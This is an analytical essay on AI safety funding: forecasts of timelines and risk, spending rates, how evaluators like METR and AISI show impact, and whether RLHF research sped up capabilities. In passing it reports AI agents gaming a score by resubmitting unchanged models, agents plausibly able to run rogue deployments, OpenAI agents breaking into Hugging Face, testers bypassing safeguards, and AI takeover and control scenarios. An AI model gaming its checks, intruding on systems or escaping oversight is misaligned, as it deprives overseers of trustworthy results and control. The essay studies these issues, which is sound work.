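Moving a forecast's median by four months rarely affects any project in the table, but a difference of a decade or more can decide whether a doctoral scholarship is worth funding. That sensitivity isn't a reason to rule scholarships out. In the worked example, a foundation that refused to fund anything sensitive to timing would get 7.5 units every time, while a decent forecast could raise its average to 7.85. Even a campaign for a pause depends somewhat on timing, because it needs enough time to win and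 then enough public support to keep the pause in force.

### A search for questions that would change minds

How dangerous AI is might matter more to a funder than when it arrives. In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an eight-week project to find out which events would change people's estimates of that danger. The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder, and through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

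The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy of under $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The median estimate fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics.

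They stayed far apart even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Much of the small change in their estimates had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after GPT-4 came out.

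The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view. For each possible crux, they estimated how likely an event was and what their risk estimate would become if it happened and if it didn't. For example, a concerned participant at 25% might give an event a 20% chance, and expect to move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. The participant expects their estimate to change but doesn't know in which direction, and the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, still average 25%.

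One of the best questions that would have an answer by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a demonstration seriously, and the concerned participants would worry less if years of progress went by without one. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to shrink the gap between the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

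The questions that mattered most to the concerned participants were about whether researchers could get AI to do what people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about AI systems caught seeking power. Economic growth and progress on many capabilities would have changed few minds on either side, though people often argue about them. One highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their views.

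The two groups differed mostly in how quickly they thought the world changes. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with the median sceptic giving this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. They gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, under a broader definition that included large falls in population or wellbeing.

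The project involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, and they were guessing how they would react to future events. The institute also points out that a question likely to settle a large disagreement is hard to find, because if one existed, people would probably disagree less already. Still, a funder who postpones a decision until the two camps agree should expect to wait well past 2030.

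### Building better questions

The institute tried another approach in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would make some final outcome more or less likely, with the probabilities on its branches. The outcome here was AI causing human extinction by 2100.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability of extinction, then named an event that would substantially change that estimate. The event usually had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030. They gave a new estimate assuming the event happened, then repeated the exercise for a later date. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough for anyone to settle later.

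Eight superforecasters then judged how much the answer to each question would change their own estimates. The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average.

The popular questions set a very low bar, since the best of them would have resolved only 0.28% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction. The best new question due by 2030 would have resolved 3.55%. It was about AI systems taking away people's rights on a large scale, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The judgements were also hasty, since the superforecasters spent no more than a minute on each question.

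Both projects use "value of information" to mean how far an answer is expected to move a belief, whether or not that belief affects a decision. A funder needs a measure that accounts for the decision too. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of Eve, who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 3% whether or not a cyberattack kills or injures a hundred people before 2030. On the institute's measure, the question of whether such an attack will happen is worth nothing to Eve. But if she runs a foundation, news of one might well lead her to pay for better hospital security.

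A forecast can also change a lot without changing where the money goes. A sceptic whose estimate of extinction risk triples from 1% to 3% may already have thought AI deserved more money. One sceptic in the 2023 project said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." To adapt the method for a funder, interviewers could ask what event would make the funder move money between projects, instead of what would change their estimate of extinction risk.

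### How fast a funder should spend

Timelines also affect how much to spend now and how much to save. Invested money grows and can pay for more research later, but it can't prevent a disaster that happens before it is spent.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, a forum post, explores this question with a simple model. A group of donors has a fixed sum and decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research. Nobody knows how much research is needed or when human-level AI will arrive. If the donors have funded enough research by then, humanity survives and they can spend the remaining money on other good things, but otherwise everyone dies.

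Under the best plan in this model, donors spend at most about 3% of the money a year if the median date is 2050. If the median is a decade away, they spend 5% a year for the first decade. If it is a century away, they spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

Cook and Corlouer (2022) arrived at much higher rates in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*. In their model, a single funder buys research and influence over AI developers. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so the first and last efforts add little and those in between add a lot. The table gives the approximate share of its money that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030, with a range where the paper gives more than one figure.

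| Median date of human-level AI | Safety is easy | Safety is moderately hard | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

A harder problem calls for faster spending if human-level AI is close, but slower spending if it is further away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. A funder with decades left can save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve, while one with eight years has to try to reach it now.

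The two models probably differ mostly because their funders have different goals. Cook and Corlouer's funder cares only about making human-level AI go well, while the donors in the simpler model also value whatever money they have left. In an earlier version of that model, leftover money had no value, and donors spent far more each decade, sometimes everything they had. For a median around 2030, the rates are 5% in one model and 25% to 35% in the other. That difference is larger than the difference within either model between a 2030 and a 2050 median, so a funder might learn more by deciding what else it could usefully do with its money than by refining its timeline.

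Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% of its money a year in 2022 and concluded that it should spend more. Funders have since done so. The fastest spending rate in the model was 35% a year, or $1.4 billion of the roughly $4 billion that Cook and Corlouer assumed was available for AI risk. The thirteen grantmakers that Manifund tracks expect to give about $1.4 billion or more in 2026. But their combined wealth has probably changed a lot, so this doesn't show that they are now spending too fast.

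The model also includes a "fire alarm", a period shortly before human-level AI arrives when the funder knows it is coming. A six-month alarm, during which the funder spends 10% of its money, improves the result by 36%. A year-long alarm with 20% of the money improves it by 56%. Knowing the date helps because the funder still has money and the model lets it turn that money into useful work quickly, whereas a real laboratory can't hire and train a hundred good researchers in six months.

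Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that their model handles research by others poorly and keeps many conditions constant over time. In some results, spending peaks after the most likely date of human-level AI. One reader of the forum copy of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this odd enough to wonder whether it counted against the whole model. Such a late peak could make sense if the funder's wealth grows fast enough, but few funders would be comfortable with the plan.

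Perhaps neither model describes how funders decide. A commenter on the simpler model thought Open Philanthropy set its savings based on whether it could find good projects. If so, a better forecast would have changed its spending little until someone proposed more good projects.

### Whether to pay for more forecasting

The strongest attack on forecasting as a cause is *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a forum post by a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market site Manifold. The critic estimates that effective altruist funders have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. For that sum, the critic expects visible results like those of other causes, such as lives saved from malaria or hens released from cages. Instead, much of the money went to websites and software. The critic argues that if forecasts were useful, funders would mainly be paying for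 answers to important questions, and that forecasting survives because people in the movement enjoy it and feel productive doing it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, after declaring a conflict of interest. The reply claims that the institute's work has affected AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, and has informed national security officials. Most of the details are confidential. In one public example, the institute's 2022 tournament helped prompt Coefficient Giving to ask for proposals for better AI benchmarks, because participants expected models to max out most existing ones within a few years.

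That example is modest but persuasive, because the forecast covered the next few years and identified something specific to fund. The confidential cases are less convincing. The institute has shown details to its funders, but outsiders can't tell whether a company would have chosen the same policy anyway, or whether the advice improved it. One commenter feared that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk had weakened company policies. The chief executive replied that the work had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts largely agree.

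In the reply, the chief executive also concedes that the institute has yet to identify which AI forecasters people should trust, and that the impact of forecasting research in general "has been far from the dream I've long had for it." The chief executive expects AI to cut the cost of a good forecast by a factor of more than a hundred, which would help with questions too narrow to justify a panel of experts.

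Supporters also point out that decisions involve forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the institute's researchers, notes that officials who debate AI risk already rely on their own predictions and other people's. This is a good reason to state a prediction openly so that others can challenge it, but not necessarily a reason for a funder to pay to improve it, since a rough guess may lead to the same grant.

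Forecasts may also have value because they persuade people. According to *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, one purpose of early work on timelines was to show that human-level AI was reasonable to discuss, and that work had already achieved much of this. The writer has since disowned the post but left it online for reference.

The critic is right that there is little public evidence of better decisions, but a small improvement would justify the cost. If forecasts made $1 billion of annual grants 1% more effective, they would be worth about $10 million a year. A funder is more likely to get that improvement from a few questions about grants it is considering than from another general forecasting site. Such questions can also take little time to set up. The organiser of an annual survey of AI forecasts, replying to a copy of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should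 stop funding it* on another forum, was unsure how much good the survey did but had spent only 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition.

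## What has safety funding achieved, and how can anyone tell?

A forecast can help a funder decide which future to prepare for, but the funder also needs to know whether its grants make that future safer. A laboratory can list the papers it published and the people it trained. Finding out whether an AI company or a government used the work takes more effort, and showing that this use made a catastrophe less likely is much harder.

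A decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence about whether grants work, as it is about forecasts of extinction. Such a decade is 90% likely if the yearly risk is 1%, and 95% likely if grants have halved that risk. Evaluators therefore have to look at papers, staff and adoption, and argue that these lead to lower risk.

### METR's path from a grant to a desk at Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that produced the time horizon measurements, is one of the easier cases to follow. In October 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) gives its share as about $17 million. RAND's *Canary* describes a plan to assess systems while companies are still developing them.

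METR's *Why donate?* lists work its donors have funded, including the time horizon research, a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them, and a report on AI agents inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for that report, along with private information about how they used the models. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the work the most rigorous independent assessment of its kind, but this is a self-assessment, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls the same work a pilot.

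METR prototyped an approach in which a developer strengthens its safeguards as its models pass certain capability tests. METR reports that many developers now have policies based on this idea, but each company writes its own policy and can change it.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team would get employee-level access. Six METR staff received office space, company hardware and tools broadly similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can make limited redactions. METR can also describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's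 three levels of access still need its permission to publish.

A month earlier, when Anthropic had only promised such access, SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) argued that METR was too small and too close to the company to be a real check on it, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The October terms partly address the worry about closeness, because METR can publish bad news. They don't address the point about authority, because a right to publish doesn't let METR stop a release. Redactions can also matter a great deal, as they did in METR's October study of Anthropic's research.

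METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from some AI company employees, but METR now refuses such donations. She also wrote that fundraising limited how many people METR could hire, because AI companies were offering such high pay. If so, donations paid for work that would not otherwise have happened.

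Any one donor's effect is harder to judge. METR's supporters include several large foundations, wealthy individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute. If other donors would have replaced any one supporter's money, each supporter changed little by giving, even though together they made METR possible.

### A government institute and a training programme

The AI Security Institute, with a budget of about £60 million a year, offers the clearest examples of tests leading to repairs. In September 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic described weaknesses that the institute's testers had found in their safeguards. Anthropic had restructured its safeguards after the testers found a way around them that worked on many kinds of request. This is better evidence than a count of papers because the fault and the repair are both specific. However, it comes from the companies, which had reason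 to present the cooperation as a success. Their own testers might also have found the same faults later. The repairs make those attacks harder, but nobody knows how many attackers would have used them.

Training programmes mostly produce careers, which take longer to assess. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, surveyed alumni of its first four rounds in 2024. Only 46% of them replied (72 people), and 78% of those were working on alignment or closely related research. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were doing such work, to about 90%, if all of them were.

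Even the exact share wouldn't show how much the programme achieved, because people who apply to MATS already want to work on safety and many would have found another way in. A better test would compare the applicants MATS accepted with those it only just rejected. The funder would still have to judge whether the extra researchers had done anything that lowered the risk.

### What an automated researcher can measure

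Some safety research gives much clearer results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes using AI agents to do safety research. The first author was in Anthropic's fellows programme, so the study is also an output of a training programme.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It then tried again, with access to the other agents' results.

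The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to perfection that the method had closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

If a model's honesty score rises from 0.40 to 0.85, the method has closed 0.45 of the 0.60 gap, or 75%. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third therefore scored zero, so agents couldn't succeed by improving one benchmark result and neglecting the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

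Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the six human proposals closed 20%. But the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. When Anthropic compared the best method from each side, the agents' method was only 20% better.

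Cost may matter more to a funder than who won. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus the cost of the chips for training. Eight hours of one human researcher's time cost $1,200.

The study's results on a more advanced model are less reliable. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The agent was trying to raise the model's score on Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through simulated conversations, and the study also used Petri to measure the final result. In the main experiments, Petri was a separate check. An earlier Anthropic experiment applied an agent's best method to Claude Sonnet 4 using the company's real training system and found no statistically significant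 improvement.

A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The true rate could be higher, because the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8.

These results show that researchers can reduce a failure they can already define and test. They are much weaker evidence about failures too rare or too new to have a benchmark. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive further training on other tasks, which is how companies make models more capable.

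Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute had explained the deeper difficulty three months earlier in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Nobody can safely put a very powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results mean for the real case. People are often bad at such judgements, and if an AI doing this research is trained to win their approval, its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

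Combining many tests doesn't necessarily help. If five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model and their errors are independent, all five will miss it once in 100,000 times, but if they share the same flaw, all five will miss it 10% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues fear that AI-written research will be closer to the second case, because the AI agents writing it share training data and methods.

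Chen and colleagues cite this argument and chose problems that already had benchmarks partly because of it. This is a traceable case of a company using publicly funded research, though we can't tell whether they would have chosen differently without it. The danger for funders is that grants with measurable results will look best at renewal, even if the largest risks lie elsewhere. Companies also have the most reason to pay for work with measurable results themselves.

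### What companies would have done anyway

A grant's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money. A September 2026 argument that this effect may be small for much of AI safety is based on two equilibria, or balances that tend to restore themselves when disturbed.

The first concerns commercial incentives. Safety work protects an AI company's reputation and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company should spend on safety until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent on capabilities. If a charity provides some of that safety work for free, the company can cut its own safety budget, an effect economists call crowding out.

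Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million on safeguards, and a charity then funds $10 million of equally useful research. If the company cuts its own safety spending to $90 million in response, which is called complete crowding out, total safety work stays the same and the company has $10 million more for other things, probably including more capable models. If it cuts only $4 million, the charity has added $6 million of safety work.

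Nobody seems to have measured which case is typical. Complete crowding out is plausible for the kind of work in Anthropic's automated study, because customers dislike models that lie to them and the company is already paying to fix this. It is less plausible for METR, because a company's own staff can run the same tests but can't provide an outsider's opinion of the company. Some outside testing would probably exist without METR, though, since Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator.

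Outside work can also make a company spend more. The model assumes that companies know what safety work is worth to them, but a tester may find a fault that the company didn't know about. When the British institute's testers found a way around Anthropic's safeguards, Anthropic had to do extra work to repair them. A published method can also help a company that would never have paid to develop it.

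The argument's author concedes that crowding out probably hasn't distorted past funding very much, because commercial incentives for work relevant to extinction were quite low until recently. The author also grants that some companies may spend more on safety than their commercial interest requires, and that employees who care about the danger may do better work than the market demands. Free safety research lets companies move money to capabilities, but the author considers this fairly unimportant because companies' safety budgets are small.

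### When preventing small failures may not help

The second equilibrium concerns how worried people are. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risks, so they put more effort into safety. Failures then become rarer, people worry less, and the effort falls again. A charity that prevents small failures may therefore lead others to do less, much as a heater beside a thermostat makes the boiler run less. Total effort would then return to roughly where it would have been without the charity.

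The author adds that preventing large but survivable failures could even be slightly harmful if those failures would lead governments to agree to a treaty. This scenario became easier to imagine in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The author thinks the incident increased companies' commercial interest in safety and everyone's awareness of risk.

Whether preventing visible incidents does net harm depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance of such an incident from 40% to 20%. Suppose also that an incident raises the chance of a strong law from 10% to 30%, and that the law would reduce the risk of a later catastrophe from 10% to 6%. The safeguard then lowers the chance of the law from 18% to 14%, which raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.16 percentage points. If it also directly lowers that risk by more than 0.16 points, it is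 still worth having. A safeguard that works only on today's models may not do that, but one that also works on later models easily could.

This example assumes that incidents lead to good laws. Governments may instead do nothing, or pass a law aimed at the last incident. The author accepts that reactions can be late, jerky, and too strong or too weak. Preventing small incidents also may not reduce the number of large ones, because early small failures might prompt repairs that prevent a bigger and more persuasive failure later. This is one reason the author calls prevention only "a bit harmful".

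Above all, the feedback works only while people survive the failures and can learn from them. The author therefore divides the future into three periods. In the first, AI systems are too weak to take over even if nobody restrains them. In the second, they could take over unless companies use AI control, meaning measures that limit the damage a hostile model can do. In the third, these measures no longer work, and people's safety depends only on the models' own goals.

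On this view, companies should hold back control measures during the first period, so that failures remain visible, and have them ready for the second. But the author isn't sure how long the measures take to install or when to begin. This makes waiting dangerous, because a company that starts six months late may lose control of its models, while starting six months early would mean losing some useful warnings. Waiting would also let preventable incidents hurt people for the sake of a political benefit that may never come.

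Funders can pay for tests that provide some of the warning an accident would, without anyone getting hurt. METR's finding that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment gave governments a reason to act before any agent had started one. An actual incident is probably more persuasive than a test.

The author recommends funding policy advocacy and research on how to verify compliance with treaties, since companies have little commercial reason to pay for either. Advocacy may also be offset if technology companies respond by spending more on lobbying. The author still expects advocates to come out ahead, partly because the public distrusts those companies. That is possible, but it is a guess about politics that funders shouldn't treat as more certain than the benefits of technical work.

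### How funders check their own judgement

Outside reviews are one way to evaluate past grants. In 2021, the independent researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed 23 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund, a small funder of AI safety and related work, had made in 2018 and 2019. Eleven had done at least as well as expected, six had done worse or failed, and there was too little information to judge the other six. The review compared results with the funder's expectations, so a project could count as a success by meeting modest goals.

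Funders can also write down predictions when they approve a grant and score them later. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports Open Philanthropy's record across all its causes, including farm animal welfare and global health. By March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring. They had marked 743 of these as true or false and judged 115 impossible to assess, leaving 487 still to be scored.

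The average Brier score was 0.217, slightly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Statisticians can split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is 0.25 when about half the events happen, as they did here. Resolution, which measures how well forecasters separate likely events from unlikely ones, was 0.037, compared with 0.25 for a perfect forecaster. That leaves only about 0.004 for miscalibration. Open Philanthropy's staff were therefore good at judging how unsure they were, but not very good at predicting which grants would meet their goals.

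The exception was predictions with at least 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time. That group had just eight predictions, so the degree of overconfidence is uncertain. Prieto notes that staff wrote most predictions in seconds or minutes, and that more careful ones might not be worth the time.

The record probably overstates the staff's accuracy a little, because staff usually scored their own predictions. Longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as shorter-range ones, but perhaps only because staff avoided long-range questions that looked too hard.

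These appear to be the latest public figures. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) reports that its grantmakers still often make such predictions. It closed its separate forecasting fund in March 2026 but continues to make important forecasting grants through other funds.

Even if grantmakers predicted every outcome correctly, that would show little about whether their grants lowered any risk. Prieto's examples of predictions include whether a group will hire staff, whether an expert will think its work "very good" and whether Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant. None of these covers what would have happened without the money. Grantmakers could add that question with little extra work by predicting whether each project they refuse to fund will go ahead anyway, then checking a year later.

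## Does safety research speed up AI development?

A grant can raise the risk even if it pays for work nobody else would have done. Safety researchers study the same models as other AI researchers, so their findings may help companies build more capable systems as well as safer ones. Guest and colleagues call this the relative progress problem. They want safeguards to advance quickly compared with capabilities, and some alignment work may have the opposite effect. They list this problem first among four ways alignment work could do harm because they expect it to do the most, though they ranked the four only roughly.

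Suppose dangerous systems are 200 weeks away and adequate safeguards are 210 weeks away, so people will be exposed for ten weeks. A project that brings the safeguards forward by six weeks and the dangerous systems forward by two cuts the exposure to six weeks. If the same project brings the dangerous systems forward by eight weeks, the exposure rises to twelve.

### Four routes from safety work to capabilities

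Safety research can speed up AI development most directly by making models more useful. A model that does what its developer intends is easier to sell, and the developer can spend the profits on training the next one. AI companies also use their own models for research, so a more useful model speeds up that work. Developers may also use a safer model more widely, which can add to their profits.

Safety researchers may also discover something that helps people design more capable models. Interpretability researchers study how trained models work, partly to catch them deceiving people. In 2023, Poli and colleagues wrote that their method for handling longer texts would not have been possible without inspiration from this field. Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental discoveries matter much overall, because so many people are trying to improve capabilities on purpose.

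Money meant for safety may also pay for capabilities research. Both kinds of research need similar skills and computing power, and reasonable people disagree about whether a given project is safety or capabilities work. A researcher who wants to build better models can therefore describe that work as safety research when applying for a grant. Large programmes with vague aims are the easiest to exploit this way.

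Finally, people who warn that AI could be extremely dangerous usually also tell their audience that it could be extremely powerful, and some listeners may decide to build it before anyone else does. Guest and colleagues think further warnings may add little to this risk, since AI's potential already gets so much attention.

### What RLHF did for chatbots

The main test case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers helped develop and which companies then used in their most popular products. A language model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. With RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers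 answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ)),

where *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 73%. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the kinds of requests tested, RLHF therefore improved answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January.

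### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until he left at the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argued that this work had been worth doing. In his view, many researchers had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in what would happen when human judges were deceived or unable to evaluate the AI's work. Building a working version made it possible to study those problems. It also provided components for more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge.

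He thought the harm was small because companies could also make a chatbot useful by training it to imitate good answers, which worked nearly as well as RLHF, and because someone else would have developed RLHF before long. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

Christiano also argued that delaying RLHF would have saved less time than it seems. Without it, people would have underestimated what language models could do, and companies would have invested less at first. Once they noticed, they would have caught up quickly, leaving less time to prepare when the systems were becoming dangerous. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen in that later period, when researchers can study the failures directly, so he would accept somewhat faster progress now in exchange for slower progress then.

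This argument is plausible, but it depends on investors being willing to spend only a limited amount, part of which early spending uses up. Early success could also attract new competitors who stay, which would speed up progress in both periods.

### The argument over ChatGPT

A critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT alone had advanced capabilities about as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. The critic said it had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, and that the public had not noticed earlier progress. He thought that even without ChatGPT, people would have recognized this progress no later than the release of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

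Christiano and the critic disagreed less than it had seemed, which became clear once the critic explained that total AI investment in 2023 was perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion. An extra $10 billion would be 2% to 5% of that, a figure Christiano was probably happy to accept. He estimated that such an increase would bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. They still disagreed about the total effect of releasing ChatGPT.

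| Assumption or estimate | Christiano | The critic |
|---|---|---|
| How much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF | Little, since imitating good dialogues would have worked about as well | At least half |
| Whether others would have developed RLHF | Yes, sooner or later | Much less certain |
| How much the extra money sped up human-level AI | About as much as other AI investment | Three to five times as much per dollar |
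| How far ChatGPT brought human-level AI forward | One to four weeks | Eight to sixteen weeks |

The third row could explain most of the difference in the last row. Suppose spending on AI doubles every year and progress depends only on spending. A permanent 2% increase in spending would then put the field about a week and a half ahead of schedule, and a 5% increase would put it nearly four weeks ahead. If each extra dollar contributes three to five times as much to progress as an ordinary dollar, these are equivalent to increases of 6–25%, and the field would be 4–17 weeks ahead.

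The critic gave two reasons for the higher estimate. A good part of the new money would go directly towards human-level AI, while much ordinary AI investment pays for applications. ChatGPT might also have made the race between companies much worse, which the critic thought fairly unlikely but very harmful if true. The multiplier of three to five was a guess, and the critic was very unsure of it. But the critic was probably right that the estimate should be higher, because Google and Microsoft responded to ChatGPT by competing to build better general models.

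How much RLHF contributed to this is harder to determine. Two OpenAI models from 2022 allow a rough comparison, because the company trained one to imitate highly rated answers and used RLHF on its successor. Christiano saw side-by-side comparisons that showed a real but modest improvement. Another commenter found the earlier model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT much better. OpenAI may have changed other parts of the training too, so neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF.

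The critic later pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which insulted and threatened some users. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, its failure would suggest that a company needed RLHF to sell a chatbot, but this is weak evidence unless we know how Microsoft trained it.

The critic can argue more convincingly that the other teams using RLHF had ties to OpenAI. Anthropic had its own version, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind used RLHF for its Sparrow chatbot in 2022, and Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on that project, had previously led RLHF work on language models at OpenAI. These ties don't show that nobody else would have developed the method, but they make the existence of several teams weaker evidence that someone would have.

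If the critic is right that RLHF deserves half the blame, it brought human-level AI forward by perhaps four to eight weeks. Whether it was still worthwhile depends on how much RLHF advanced safeguards, which neither of them estimated. One commenter argued that if others would have invented RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that most research has its effect this way. He is right, but the same reasoning applies to the harm. If others would have developed RLHF two years later, his work added two years of both safety research based on it and better products.

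Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, objects more broadly that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophe even if it succeeds, because an obedient system can still help someone build a weapon. He thinks the main danger is the power that very advanced AI would give people, including the ability to make dangerous technologies cheaply, whether or not the AI escapes human control. Nielsen admires Christiano's honesty but thinks Christiano only partly faces up to how much his own work will hasten very advanced AI.

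Someone who mainly fears AI escaping human control will give RLHF more credit than Nielsen does, even if both accept every number in the table. But RLHF also lets developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which reduces the danger that worries Nielsen as long as developers keep control of those models.

### The grant to OpenAI

In 2017, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, paid over three years. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, but this grant was for general support, and most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI. In return, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing its work on safety and governance.

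Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit of the grant to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and acknowledged that the case for the grant depended on that partnership. Its staff thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on risk. They found it hard to plan ten years ahead and preferred to be able to respond to whatever happened. They also hoped to make safety a more respectable subject and a better career for leading AI researchers.

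Open Philanthropy did not discuss in its published case whether the money might speed up AI. It did disclose that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties made it more important for someone independent to argue against the decision, though they don't show that it was wrong.

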